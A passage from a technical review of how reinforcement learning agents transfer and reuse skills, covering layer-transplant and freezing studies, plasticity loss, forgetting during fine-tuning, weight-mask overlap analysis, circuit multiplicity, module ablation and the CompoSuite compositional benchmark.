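Tyo and Lipton (2020), in *How Transferable Are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?*, cut the network in a different place to find out how much of an agent's training time goes into learning to see the game and how much into learning to play it. They trained a parent agent on each of three Atari games, *Berzerk*, *Krull* and *River Raid*, until it matched the best reported score. They then copied the first two or first four of its five layers into a new agent, gave the other layers random weights, and trained the new agent on the same game or one of the other two. They either froze the copied layers or fine-tuned them. With three runs for each combination, the study took 111 runs over 35 days.

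The most informative comparison copies layers between agents trained on the same game. With four layers frozen, the new agent has to learn only the output layer, and a solution certainly exists, because the parent played well using its own output layer on the same features. In *Krull*, such agents learned faster than the parent had and scored higher, but in *Berzerk* they gained nothing. In *River Raid*, no agent with four frozen layers learned a useful policy, even when the layers came from a *River Raid* agent.

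In *River Raid*, the agent had useful features but could not learn to use them, so a failed freezing test does not show that useful features are absent. One likely cause is that an agent with a random output layer plays badly at first and so collects experience of bad play, while the parent's final features had adapted to the situations that arise in good play. Tyo and Lipton read the *Berzerk* result as a sign that all the difficulty of that game lies in learning the policy. The *River Raid* result weakens that inference, because the same test can fail even when the features are good.

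Fine-tuning the copied layers removed most of the harm. In *River Raid*, all six kinds of transplant did worse than training from scratch when the copied layers were frozen, but only two did worse when they were fine-tuned. Transfer was also asymmetric, since layers from game A could help in game B even if layers from B did not help in A.

In *Krull*, two frozen layers from *River Raid* gave no benefit, so their features were of no direct use. When the same layers were fine-tuned, they beat random weights. Part of the gain from fine-tuning may therefore come from a better starting point for training rather than from features the new agent keeps using. This is only suggestive, since the evidence covers three games with three runs per condition.

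### What later work has frozen

Studies from 2025 and 2026 confirm that the effect of freezing depends on the part and the task. In *TD-JEPA* (2025), a method that pretrains representations for agents, frozen representations sometimes outperformed full fine-tuning in a maze domain but limited the agent's performance in a suite of simulated control tasks.

*Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) compares three versions of the same robot policy, each with a different training setup for the image encoder, the part of the network that turns camera images into features. The policy succeeded in 97.0% of attempts when the encoder was pretrained and continued to train, 77.2% when it was pretrained and then frozen, and 78.1% when it was trained from random weights. Pretraining therefore raised the success rate by about 19 percentage points when the encoder could adapt.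 Comparing only the frozen encoder with the one trained from random weights would have missed this benefit.

Freezing part of an agent can also protect a behaviour it has already learned. In *Freeze, Don't Clone*, Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) pretrained agents on recorded data, then continued training by trial and error without access to that data. Usually, the part of the agent that imitates behaviour keeps training on whatever the agent now does. This quickly erased the pretrained behaviour and made the agent's actions less diverse, which left the critic with less to learn from. Freezing that part while the critic kept learning gave substantially better results with three algorithms in seven sets of tasks.

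*Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026) trains an agent to correct the actions of a pretrained robot policy. When the researchers copied and froze only the visual encoder and started the actor from random weights, the critic's average training error over 25,000 updates fell by 52% on one task and 47% on another, nearly as much as with full pretraining. Most of the critic's benefit therefore seems to come from visual features. In another run, they copied the actor too and kept the encoder frozen. Success on the earlier tasks dropped from 92.5% to about 7% on both occasions. Changes to the actor alone must have caused this, since the encoder had not changed. The result comes from a single random seed, and a lower critic error does not guarantee a better policy.

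### Loss of plasticity

An agent may fail to learn a second task because it learned nothing useful from the first, or because long training has made its network less able to learn, an effect called loss of plasticity. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes two forms of this loss. A network may become unable to fit new data, or it may fit the data but perform poorly on inputs it has not seen. Plasticity loss can cancel out the benefit of an old skill, leaving a transfer score near zero.

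The cause of poor learning is harder to identify in reinforcement learning than elsewhere. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) points out that the agent's policy determines what data it gets, so an agent may learn poorly because its network has lost plasticity, the ability to keep learning, or because it never reached the informative states. The test setup can also exaggerate the loss of plasticity. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026), the loss depended strongly on how abruptly one task replaced another, and most benchmarks switch tasks all at once.

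Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024), in *Reset & Distill*, found a case that plasticity loss does not explain. They trained agents for three million steps on each of three robot tasks in a row, which were sweeping an object into a goal, pushing one around a wall and closing a window. An agent trained from scratch learned the pushing task well, but agents that had first trained on sweeping failed at it completely, whether they used SAC or PPO, two common algorithms. Some standard signs of lost plasticity were present, such as many inactive units, but others indicated the opposite. Four published remedies for plasticity loss did not bring performance close to that of an agent trained from scratch. The agents then did much better on the third task, which a network that had lost plasticity should not have been able to do.

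To find out how common this was, they ran 780 two-task experiments covering 39 pairs, ten seeds and both algorithms. The damage depended on the tasks, their order and the algorithm. With SAC, tasks from the pushing group seldom harmed the task that followed but suffered when they came second. PPO generally suffered more than SAC.

One method avoids harm from earlier tasks by resetting the actor and critic to random weights for every task and copying each finished policy into a separate network that stores all the skills. A variant that reset the learning network but gave it features from the network storing the old skills still struggled with the second task. Since the learning network had been reset, damage to its weights from earlier training could not fully explain the difficulty, and the old features themselves seem to have interfered. On a sequence chosen because its tasks interfere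 badly, the average change in final success rate relative to training from scratch was −0.50 for ordinary fine-tuning with SAC, −0.51 for ClonEx-SAC and −0.04 with resets. The near-zero result also means that the reset agents gained nothing from their earlier tasks when learning new ones, because the method gives up reuse during learning.

Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, separated these effects in a grid world where the agent has to combine objects in the right order. The agent trained on ten sets of tasks in turn. With moderately varied sets, its success rate after training on each set rose from 0.69 on the first to 0.94 on the tenth. With highly varied sets, it rose only from 0.79 on the third to 0.81 on the tenth.

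The agent's success on the first set rose from 0.77 to 0.93 over the same period without further practice on it, so the network was still learning, which counts against lost plasticity as the cause of the plateau. A published remedy for plasticity loss did not lift the plateau, and neither did replaying old tasks, separate output layers for each set, larger networks or a different architecture. Seth and colleagues conclude that plasticity or capacity alone can't account for the plateau. They suggest that training kept improving what the sets had in common at the expense of what was particular to each new one. They tried the remedies one at a time, so a combination might still work.

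### Forgetting before the skill is needed

An agent can also lose a useful skill before getting a chance to use it. Suppose an agent has learned to open a chest with the key already in hand, and its new task begins without the key. At first it never reaches the chest, so it trains only on navigating corridors and finding the key, and each update to the shared weights can disturb its ability to open chests. By the time it can fetch the key, it may have to learn to open chests again.

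Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, showed that an agent can lose a pretrained skill during fine-tuning before reaching the task that needs it. They trained a simulated robot arm to do four tasks in order: hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push an object around a wall. The pretrained policy could already do the last two. With ordinary fine-tuning, it learned the whole sequence no faster than an agent trained from scratch, so judging by a transfer score, the earlier training would have seemed useless. But testing each stage separately showed that success on the last stage had fallen to zero after 100,000 steps, while the agent was still learning the early stages.

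Adding behavioural cloning on the states from pretraining let the agent complete all four stages 80% of the time. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent pretrained on the rooms from Room 7 onward got steadily worse at Room 7 during fine-tuning, until it started reaching that room again after about 20 million steps. In the dungeon game *NetHack*, a pretrained agent that rarely left the first level scored about 5,000 points, and ordinary fine-tuning made it worse. Fine-tuning with a penalty for departing from the pretrained policy doubled its score to more than 10,000.

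Their analysis also shows why recovery is weak evidence of reuse. When the fine-tuned robot relearned the last stage, the probability it gave to the original policy's actions did not return to its earlier level. It had found a different solution. An agent that loses a skill and regains it may reach the same score in a different way, which a learning curve cannot show.

The cloning result doesn't show how much the copied weights contribute, because the method also trains the agent on stored examples of the old behaviour throughout fine-tuning. To find out, one would need to give the same examples to an agent that started from random weights.

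Vezzani, Tirumala and colleagues (2022), in *SKILLS*, avoided the problem by leaving the old skills unchanged. A scheduler runs the frozen skills to collect experience, and a new policy learns the task from that experience alone, so the old knowledge passes through data rather than weights. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) also tests copying a pretrained policy separately from copying the data it collected, and finds that the two tests can rank pretraining methods differently.

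### Shuffled inputs

None of these controls rules out the possibility that copied weights are simply easier to train. A test could follow the shuffled-image experiments of Neyshabur and colleagues. After training the agent on the first task, the researcher would train it on the second with its inputs shuffled in a fixed random order, whether those inputs are the pixels on an Atari screen or the twelve numbers that a robot agent receives. The old features and procedures would be useless because their inputs would no longer mean the same thing, so any remaining speed-up would have to come mainly from the weights being easier to train.

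Neither Wołczyk and colleagues in 2022 nor Tyo and Lipton report such a test. It would be particularly useful for the critic, whose benefit was large, depended little on the earlier task and vanished when its weights were frozen. The same pattern would appear if the copied critic only gave training a better starting point.

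## What shared weights show and do not show

Copying layers from one agent to another moves each layer whole, but a skill such as fetching a key may use only some of the weights in several layers. A finer method takes one network that has learned several tasks and identifies the individual weights each task needs. If the door task and the chest task need the same weights, the agent may have a single key-fetching skill that serves both. But two tasks can need the same weights without sharing a skill, and a network can store the same skill twice in separate weights.

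### Learning a weight mask

Researchers identify the weights a task uses with a weight mask, a set of learned on/off switches, one for each weight. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) developed a version that later work on agents has adapted.

The method starts with a network that has been trained in the usual way, and its weights are then frozen. The next step is to choose a target task that is part of what the network can already do, such as addition alone for a network that both adds and multiplies. Each weight then gets an adjustable number l, its logit, and the probability that the weight stays switched on is σ(l) = 1 / (1 + e^(−l)). This probability starts at 0.9 for every weight.

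During mask training, the program switches each weight on or off at random according to its probability and runs the network on examples of the target task. It then adjusts the logits that set these probabilities in small steps to reduce the network's errors, leaving the weights themselves unchanged. Calculating the adjustments requires a slope, which an on/off switch doesn't have, so the program runs the network with the real switches but uses a smooth approximation of them for this calculation. The switches must be on or off because a mask that could scale each weight freely might make the network compute something new.

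So far, the mask has no reason to drop any weights, so the researchers add a penalty:

loss = error on the target task + α × (sum of all logits)

The penalty pushes every logit down, and only weights whose removal would raise the error keep high logits. After training, the mask keeps the weights whose probability is above 0.5 and sets the rest to zero. The remaining weights form the subnetwork for the target task.

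The penalty strength α can change the conclusion. A penalty that is too weak leaves unneeded weights in every mask, so the tasks seem to share more weights than they do, while one that is too strong removes weights that the task needs. To choose α, Csordás and colleagues train a mask on everything the network can do, raise α until performance starts to drop, and then lower it slightly. They also found that networks too small for their task share more weights.

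A mask might also create an ability instead of revealing one, since a well-chosen mask can produce useful behaviour even in a network with random weights. To check this, Csordás and colleagues masked about half of a network's layers and left the others intact. Accuracy fell only a little in almost every case, which suggests that the masked layers still did much the same job as before.

### Scoring the overlap

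The usual score for the overlap between two masks is intersection over union (IoU), the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in at least one. Intersection over minimum (IoMin) divides the same intersection by the size of the smaller mask. The two scores differ most when one task uses many more weights than the other. In one of the networks that Csordás and colleagues studied, multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Even if multiplication had used every addition weight, the IoU would have been 1/3.8, or about 0.26, while the IoMin would have been 1.

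Unrelated masks also overlap by chance. Suppose two masks each keep a fraction p of the weights at random. A given weight is in both with probability p² and in at least one with probability 2p − p², so the expected IoU is

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

The same reasoning gives the expected overlap of four unrelated masks, measured as the number of weights in all four divided by the number in at least one.

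| Fraction of weights each mask keeps | Chance IoU of two masks | Chance overlap of four masks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | below 0.001 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

An IoU of 0.5 is therefore strong evidence of overlap if the masks keep a tenth of the weights, but no evidence if they keep two-thirds. The highest IoU one can expect is slightly below 1. When Csordás and colleagues trained two masks on the same target task in an image network, the average IoU was 0.93.

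Some training methods also determine part of the overlap in advance. *TSN-Affinity* (2026) describes an agent that learns a series of tasks from recorded experience, with a mask for each task. In one setting, a new task can use only weights that no earlier task has taken, so the overlap is zero however similar the tasks are. In the other, it can also use the earlier tasks' weights, which stay frozen. In *Policy Search, Retrieval, and Composition via Task Similarity in Collaborative Agentic Systems* (2025), every agent has the same frozen network, and each policy is a mask over it. Any two policies therefore draw on the same set of weights, and everything the agents have learned is in the masks.

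### Two additions in separate weights

Csordás and colleagues tested whether networks use different weights for different functions, and whether they use the same weights when they have to perform the same function again. They found a good deal of specialization but little reuse.

To test the first property, they trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers and output the last two digits of the result. An extra input specified the operation. Both operations used the same input and output units, which would encourage the network to share weights. The two masks overlapped more in the input and output layers than in between. With the addition mask on, a feedforward network (one that passes its input straight through its layers) scored 100% on addition and 0% on multiplication, because it added the numbers even when the input specified multiplication. The separation was only partial.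 After they removed the addition weights, the feedforward network got 69% of multiplications right, and a recurrent network, which keeps a memory from step to step, got 6%.

To test the second property, the researchers gave networks two pairs of numbers and asked for both sums. Each pair had its own input and output units. One adder could have handled both pairs, but the networks mostly learned a separate one for each. The table shows accuracy after the researchers removed the weights needed for the first sum. Guessing would give 1%.

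| Network | First sum | Second sum |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 20% | 94% |
| Recurrent, both pairs together | 2% | 100% |
| Recurrent, one pair after the other | 4% | 96% |

The last row most resembles an agent's situation, because the network did the two sums at different times and could have used the same weights for both.

Part of this separation comes from the set-up, since separate input and output units cannot share weights. When the researchers removed only the weights between the input and output layers, the recurrent network scored 97% on the second sum, but the feedforward network fell to 62%. To check that the method can detect sharing, they also copied the input and output weights of one pair to the other, so that the layers in between could not distinguish the pairs. The masks for those layers then overlapped almost perfectly.

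In the next experiment, the network learned one task after another, as an agent might. It learned to recognise handwritten digits eleven times, with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order for each task. Only the first layer had to change to undo each shuffle, and the researchers reset it for every task, so the later layers could in principle have been reused completely. But while the network had spare capacity, less than 20% of a new task's weights came from earlier tasks. Sharing rose once the capacity ran out, or when the researchers started each new mask with a strong preference for old weights.

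The proposed explanation is that networks have trouble sending information to the right place. To use one adder for two sums, the network has to bring both pairs of numbers to it in the same format and send the results to different outputs. Ordinary weights move and transform information at the same time, so learning a second adder may be easier. In these experiments, sharing depended more on whether two functions had the same inputs and outputs than on whether they did the same computation.

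In the key example, the agent sees the same kind of image and has the same actions in both mazes. Under those conditions, these networks shared weights even between addition and multiplication, so some weight overlap is likely whether or not the agent reuses a procedure.

A network can learn separate solutions, with separate weights, for cases that follow a single rule. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves, with all the combinations in the training data. They then trained a mask over the weights on examples in which "jump" appeared only by itself. The masked network did badly on commands that combined "jump" with other words, although the full network could do them. In the recurrent network, the mask had removed almost half of the output weights for the jump move. This suggests that the network had learned case by case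 when to produce a jump, using some weights only for the combinations.

### Separate parts within one task

Later results on image and language networks were more favourable. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained networks to pick the odd one out of four images. In three images, one shape was inside another and touching it, and the fourth broke this rule. A network could solve the task by detecting "inside" and "touching" separately and combining the answers, or by learning one template for the whole arrangement.

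The researchers trained a mask for "inside" alone and tested the subnetwork it selected. If the network handles "inside" and "touching" separately, this subnetwork should do well on images that differ in "inside" and badly on images that differ in "touching", and deleting it from the full network should have the opposite effect. The image networks generally showed this pattern, and so did a small language model that had to notice, for example, whether a subject or a verb was singular. But some networks that had to judge touching and the number of shapes handled touching in a small subnetwork and the number of shapes across a wider part of the network.

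Lepori and colleagues repeated the procedure on networks with random weights. Masks could still find subnetworks that solved the target part, but deleting them did not produce the pattern expected of a modular network. This supports the main finding and shows why a successful subnetwork is not enough to establish modularity. Three sets of results, including those for the number of shapes, did not differ significantly from those of random networks. They had also chosen the mask-training settings that gave the largest effect in the deletion test, which favours finding modules, and used the same settings for the random networks without retuning them.

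These findings are compatible with the double-addition result. Lepori and colleagues asked whether two different functions within one task have separate weights, and Csordás and colleagues asked whether one function needed in two places has a single set of weights. A network can have separate weights for different functions and still have more than one set of weights for the same function. For an agent, separate weights would mean that fetching the key and opening the door are separable, and shared weights would mean that the chest task uses the same fetching procedure. Lepori and colleagues also point out that the researcher has to specify in advance which parts to look for.

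### An underwater agent that shares nearly everything

*Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (Liu, Laux and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to an agent that learned several tasks together. The agent steers a simulated underwater vehicle towards a crab, a shell or an octopus. It has one input for each species, set to 1 for the current target and 0 for the others. The researchers first tried the method on a simpler agent that collects objects of one of four colours in a grid world. Both agents choose actions using a value function and have no separate actor, so the masks cover the value function's weights. The researchers trained each mask to keep the value estimates for one task as close as possible to the full network's.

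| Result | Grid world | Underwater simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Weights removed by pruning | 12.82% | 33.37% |
| Remaining weights that all tasks use | 96.84% | 98.23% |
| Remaining weights specific to a task | 1.58% | 1.45% |
| Task-specific weights that connect to the task inputs | 81.25% | 85.46% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the network makes substantial use of shared knowledge and needs few weights to tell the tasks apart. They report no chance baseline, but the pruning figures allow a rough estimate. In the grid world, each mask keeps about 0.87 of the weights, so two unrelated masks would have an IoU of 0.77, and four would have 57% of their weights in common. In the underwater simulator, each mask keeps about 0.67, so two unrelated masks would have an IoU of 0.5, and three would have about 31% of their weights in common. The observed 97% and 98% are far higher, so chance does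 not explain the overlap.

Random masks are a weak baseline, however, because every task needs the weights that bring in the vehicle's position and surroundings, and this alone would make the masks similar. The strength of the penalty could also matter, but Liu and colleagues do not report it. Their masks kept 67% to 87% of the weights, while those of Lepori and colleagues kept 0.4% to 42% of the weights they covered in one of the image networks. The networks are very different, but a mask that removes so little may still contain many weights that its task does not need. One could check this by raising the penalty until performance starts to fall and then measuring the overlap again.

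The underwater figure has another weakness, which is that the full agent had not learned its tasks well. Both the full agent and its pruned versions tended towards a poor policy that scored about the same for every species. An agent that behaves much the same whatever its target has little need for different weights for different targets. The grid-world agent is better evidence, since most of its subnetworks did best on their own colour, although the one for blue was less consistent.

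The finding about the task inputs follows largely from how the researchers encoded the tasks. When the agent is searching for a shell, the crab input is 0, so the weights from that input have no effect. The penalty will remove them from the shell mask, whatever the agent has learned. Weights from the task inputs are therefore almost certain to be classified as task-specific. Of the remaining weights, only about 0.3% in the grid world and 0.2% in the underwater simulator are specific to a task. Liu and colleagues leave it to future work to remove the task-input weights from the full network and see how much the agent depends on them.

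### Same weights, different skill

A small difference in weights can produce a large difference in skill. Suppose a unit adds up 100 inputs, each 0 or 1, and switches on when the total is above 0.5, so it detects whether any input is 1. Suppose it then gets one more input, a task input with a weight of −99. When the task input is 1, the unit switches on only if the other inputs add up to more than 99.5, which requires all 100 of them to be 1.

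Both functions need all 100 ordinary weights, and only the second needs the extra one. The two masks therefore have an IoU of 100/101, or 0.99, although one function tests for "any" and the other for "all". A real agent is unlikely to be this extreme, but the underwater result looks similar, with nearly all the weights shared and the rest connected mostly to the inputs that identify the task. That result is compatible with a single navigation skill and a choice of target, but also with larger differences in what the shared weights compute.

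The earlier study *REVEAL-IT* (Ao, Khan and colleagues, 2024) trained agents on household tasks and displayed which parts of the policy changed most during each subtask. The parts for "open microwave 1" and "take apple 1 from microwave 1" overlapped, which the researchers attributed to a shared need to know where the microwave is. That is plausible, but they did not disturb the shared part to see whether both subtasks failed. The overlap might instead reflect general features of the kitchen or movements that both subtasks use.

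Ao and colleagues also noticed that the parts that changed most during training increasingly overlapped with the parts that were active in testing. Some of this overlap is expected because two layers of the policy use units that output zero when inactive, and the weights leading into such a unit do not change on examples where it is inactive. The weights leading into units that are often active therefore get the most training.

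Separate sets of weights can implement the same skill, so finding them does not show that an agent has learned separate skills. The two adders in the double-addition task, for example, used different weights but gave the same answers to the same questions. Similarly, an agent could learn a second procedure for fetching keys while training on the chest task. The old procedure might still have raised the agent's transfer score by leading it to the key early in training. A low overlap after training would then show that the final agent does not reuse the old weights, but not that the old skill was useless.

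### Many circuits for one behaviour

An overlap score compares one subnetwork for each task, but a task may have many candidate subnetworks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to test every possible subnetwork, or "circuit". In a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, they found 85 different circuits that each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly.

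They then tried to explain each circuit as a combination of simple logical operations such as AND and OR. On average, 535.8 different explanations fitted each circuit, 45,543 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including at least one for each algorithm.

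The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as layer width increased from two to five units, and no network in these experiments had only one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but the reduction levelled off after about four functions. This may be relevant to agents that learn many tasks, since each additional task leaves the network with less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

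An overlap score can therefore depend on which circuit the mask training finds. Suppose an agent has two circuits, P and Q, that can each fetch the key in either maze. If the door mask contains P and the chest mask contains Q, the IoU could be close to zero. If both contain P, it could be close to 1, even though the agent is the same. Csordás and colleagues found that repeated masks overlapped by 93%, but a procedure this consistent could still return the same circuit every time while others exist. They saw signs of such redundancy in the double-addition networks. When they removed the middle-layer weights for one sum but left the input and output layers whole, accuracy was still around 90% on both sums.

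Méloux and colleagues suggest that any circuit may be good enough if it lets researchers predict or control a network. An engineer who wants to stop an agent from fetching keys does not need the only possible description of how it does so. The claim that two tasks use the same piece is more demanding because it depends on which piece the researcher has identified. As one stricter requirement, Méloux and colleagues suggest also showing that the parts left out of a circuit make no difference to the behaviour. Their networks are tiny, and nobody has counted the circuits in a large agent, but they found no sign that the problem of multiple circuits disappears with size.

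### Disabling a module in a policy

Applying the causal test for reuse to the weights that two tasks share avoids part of this problem. If the agent can no longer do anything without those weights, they probably handle something more general than fetching keys, such as vision. If removing them changes nothing, the agent may still normally use them to fetch keys, because it may have a second copy of the skill.

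Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, changed the training to encourage modules, then tested them in this way. They trained agents in small grid worlds to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles, or to go to one of two keys. They gave each unit in the policy network a position on an imaginary map and penalised weights more heavily if they connected distant units. They also occasionally swapped the positions of units to shorten the connections. The networks gradually split into groups of units with few connections between the groups.

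They then identified the groups automatically with a modified version of a standard algorithm for finding communities in networks. The algorithm grouped units by both how strongly they were connected and how closely their activity rose and fell together. Each group controlled movement along one axis, such as left and right.

To test this, the researchers set all the weights of one module to −50 just before running the agent. In a three-dimensional world, disabling one module reduced forward and backward moves by 83%. In one of the key-finding agents, disabling the up-and-down module reduced those moves by 95%. The separation was weaker with a lighter penalty, where disabling one module reduced up and down moves by 91%, but disabling the other reduced left and right moves by only 42%.

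Setting weights to −50 could suppress an action because the module connects to that action's output, whatever the module computes. Reversing the sign of every weight in a module is a more informative test. When the researchers did this, the agent often kept moving along the same axis but went the wrong way. In the key-finding agent, up and down moves led to 37 successes per failure with the module intact, 9 successes per failure with it disabled, and 1 success per 103 failures with the signs reversed. The module evidently helped determine both whether to move and which way.

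The more modular agents performed somewhat worse. At the point where modules appeared, the average return fell by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle worlds, but by only 0.8% in the key-finding world. The pruned networks also had about 90% fewer weights. In the video game *Pong*, the same training produced only one module, probably because the paddle moves along only one axis. The pruned network still revealed that the agent depended heavily on its opponent's position. When the researchers removed that input and retrained the agent, its performance fell only slightly.

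The modules in the grid worlds affect behaviour and can be disabled largely separately, which meets two of the conditions for a reusable sub-skill. But Soligo and colleagues used a penalty to encourage these modules, so the result does not show that agents develop them without it. The worlds also suited a division into modules, since each object's position came as separate coordinates and each action moved the agent along one axis. In the key-finding world, both modules needed the input that identified the right key, however strong the penalty. Each network learned only one task, and the experiments did not move a module into a second task or test whether a network would reuse it after further training.

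## Testing agents on new combinations of familiar parts

To find out whether an agent can combine what it has learned, researchers usually leave the network unaltered and test it on held-out combinations of parts the agent has practised, but never together. Disabling modules in a network that has learned a single task cannot show whether the agent has this ability.

### Chains of functions

The most developed tests of this kind concern functional composition, in which every single action comes out of a chain of stages. Mendez, van Seijen and Eaton (2022), in *Modular Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neural Composition*, define it formally. A task is a composition of subproblems if its best policy π* can be built by chaining solutions m₁, m₂ and so on to those subproblems:

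π*(s) = (m₁ ∘ m₂ ∘ …)(s)

The sign ∘ means that one function takes another's output as its input. A family of tasks then forms a graph whose nodes are solutions to subproblems. Each task is a path through the graph from the agent's observations to its actions, and two tasks overlap where their paths share a node.

Suppose an agent is trained to move a box with a Panda robot arm, a box with a Jaco arm, and a plate with the Panda arm. It is then tested on a held-out task, moving a plate with the Jaco arm. If the agent has learned to control the Jaco arm and to grip a plate as separate functions, it has the skills the new task requires, whereas three unrelated policies would not include a suitable one.

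Neither a copied critic nor weights that are easier to train can explain zero-shot success on the held-out task, because the agent does not train on that task. Exploration habits are also an unlikely explanation, since a robot arm rarely puts a plate on a shelf by chance.

### 256 tasks for a robot arm

Mendez and colleagues built CompoSuite on this principle. Every task in this simulated benchmark combines one element from each of four axes.

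| Axis | Elements | Why they need different behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | IIWA, Jaco, Panda, Gen3 | The arms differ in size, joints and strength |
| Object | box, hollow box, plate, dumbbell | The gripper has to take the box from above, the hollow box and plate by an edge, and the dumbbell by its bar |
| Obstacle | none, wall before the object, doorway before the object, wall before the goal | Each blocks a different part of the space |
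| Objective | pick and place, push, drop in a trash can, put on a shelf | Each needs its own sequence of steps |

Four elements on each of four axes give 4⁴ = 256 tasks. The rules discourage solving one task with the behavior meant for another. For example, a pushing task ends if the arm lifts the object, so the agent can't pick it up and place it instead. The agent earns partial rewards for stages such as reaching, grasping and lifting, and the full reward of 1 only for completing the task. At least one agent in the study had some success on 255 of the 256 tasks, so nearly all of them are learnable.

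Mendez and colleagues compared three kinds of agent, all trained with PPO for 10 million steps per task. Single-task agents learned one task each and shared nothing, so they could not attempt unseen tasks. The multi-task agent used one ordinary network for all the training tasks. The modular agent had 16 small networks, one for each element, and about as many weights in total as the multi-task agent.

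To push a plate with the Gen3 arm and no obstacle, the modular agent uses four of its modules in a fixed order: no obstacle, plate, push, Gen3. The obstacle module reads the part of the observation that describes the obstacle. The plate module combines the obstacle module's output with the object's position, the push module adds the goal's position, and the Gen3 module adds the state of the arm and outputs the joint movements. Training on a task changes only the modules selected for it, so the plate module learns from every task with a plate and no others. The modules are built in, so experiments with this agent cannot establish whether networks develop modules on their own.

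### Training settings and results

The difficulty of the test depends on which tasks the agent trains on. In the uniform setting, the agent trains on 56 or 224 tasks drawn at random from the 256. In a smaller version limited to the 64 tasks with the IIWA arm, it trains on 32. In the restricted setting, one chosen element appears in only one of the 56 training tasks, and the agent is tested on the other 63 tasks that contain it. If the element is pick and place, for example, the agent practises that objective with only one arm, one object and one obstacle.

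The table shows the success rate on unseen tasks, averaged over three random seeds.

| Training tasks | Multi-task agent | Modular agent |
|---|---|---|
| 56 of all 256 | 18% | 8% |
| 224 of all 256 | 41% | 88% |
| 32 of the 64 IIWA tasks | 49% | 12% |
| 56, only one of them pick and place | 9% | 1% |

The single-task agents succeeded about 40% of the time on their own tasks. With 56 training tasks, the modular and multi-task agents did only slightly better than that in training. With 224 training tasks, the modular agent succeeded about twice as often as the single-task agents, while the multi-task agent did not improve.

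The modular agent needed to train on many more combinations than its design suggests. Each module took part in about 14 tasks when there were 56, and in 56 when there were 224. A plate module trained with only a few other modules can learn to depend on the exact form of their outputs and then fail when combined with a new module. A network built from separate modules can therefore still be unable to recombine them.

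The multi-task agent succeeded on 41% of the unseen combinations, but its success on the tasks it trained on was not far above 40%, so it lost little when the combination was new. Its main difficulty was apparently learning the tasks at all. Mendez and colleagues suggest that it used separate capacity for each task and ran out, but an agent that only stored separate solutions should have done much worse on unseen tasks than on familiar ones. A low score on unseen tasks is weak evidence about composition unless the training score is high.

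### How new is a new combination?

A held-out task has 12 close neighbours, which differ from it in only one element (three alternatives on each of four axes). On average, the training set includes about 10.5 of them when it has 224 tasks, about 2.6 when it has 56, and about one in the restricted setting. Success falls steeply partly because the training set includes fewer of these neighbours.

Holding out every task that contains a particular pair of elements is a stricter test than holding out tasks at random. *A Large Recurrent Action Model* (2024) trains on 240 CompoSuite tasks and holds out all 16 that combine the Panda arm with the wall in front of the object. In the random split with 224 training tasks, about 14 of the training tasks would include that pair.

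An agent can also pass some held-out tasks while ignoring an axis. One that always grips as if the object were a box can still succeed on every held-out box task, or about a quarter of a balanced test set. An agent that has not learned to handle one of the axes could therefore score 18% or 9%. An agent that always takes a detour, as if there were a wall, could pass more than a quarter of the tasks, because the detour also works when there is no wall.

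An agent that ignores the obstacle does not face a new combination in a held-out task, because it has almost certainly practised the same arm, object and objective with a different obstacle.

Mendez and colleagues tested for this by giving agents trained on 224 tasks a description with one wrong element. Naming the wrong arm, object or objective consistently and substantially reduced performance. Naming the wrong obstacle mattered much less, especially to the multi-task agent, which had learned to largely ignore obstacles. Part of its 41% may therefore come from tasks that were new only in an element it hardly used.

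They also tested whether the agents were simply reusing the policy from a similar training task. For each unseen task with some success, they found the neighbouring training task whose policy worked best on it and checked whether that policy's success rate predicted the agent's own. That rate explained only 19% of the variation for the multi-task agent and 3% for the modular one. The relationship would have been strong for an agent that ignored obstacles entirely, so the multi-task agent evidently used some information about the obstacle. The test covers only reuse of a single neighbouring policy, and a network could also blend several.

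The clearest example of a skill that stayed tied to its training context comes from the restricted setting. The multi-task agent had trained on only one pick-and-place task. It succeeded on 30% of unseen pick-and-place tasks that used the same arm, and on 3% of those that used a different arm. Sharing the object or the obstacle made much less difference (for each, 14% when shared and 8% when not). The agent had learned something closer to picking and placing with one particular arm than to a general pick-and-place skill.

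### What the task description contributes

In these tests the agent receives a description of the task along with its observations. The description is 16 digits in four groups of four, and a single 1 in each group marks the element in use. For example, pushing a plate with the Gen3 arm and no obstacle is 0001 0010 1000 0100.

The agent needs this description because the rest of the observation leaves out much of what distinguishes the tasks. It gives the object's position but not its shape, and the obstacle's position but not where the free space is. The wall and the doorway in front of the object always stand in the same place. Without the description, the agent would have to find out by trial and error what it is facing.

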